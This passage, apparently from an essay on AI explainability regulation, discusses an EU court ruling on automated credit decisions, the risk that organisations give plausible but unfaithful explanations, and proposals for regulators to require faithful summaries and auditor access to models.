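The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of an older right to information under data protection law. In February 2025, it ruled that a customer who had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. In effect, it rejected the list of weights as an explanation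 and suggested something like the smallest change that would reverse a decision.

A bigger weakness of these duties is that an organisation could appear to comply by giving a plausible but wrong explanation. Article 86 doesn't set a permitted error or a test of faithfulness. A bank could fit a simple model to its network's decisions and report that model's reasons, even if the network works differently. ProPublica's model of COMPAS may have differed from the real system in this way. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring the bank to show that the reported reason still holds when other features change.

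Amodei opposes making companies scan their models at this stage because it isn't clear what such a law should require. He would instead make them disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release.

Suzuki and Wang advise regulators to assume that explanations will always be incompletely faithful, and researchers to explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. This advice is sensible for human-readable explanations of a whole language model, although it can be hard to know in advance which parts matter, as with the loan network's secret code. It goes too far as a general rule, because an explanation of one decision or a proof about one property can be completely faithful. Software can also use a completely faithful description that is too long for any person to read. A regulator could therefore require both a readable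 summary that states its known errors and access to the full model for auditors and their software.
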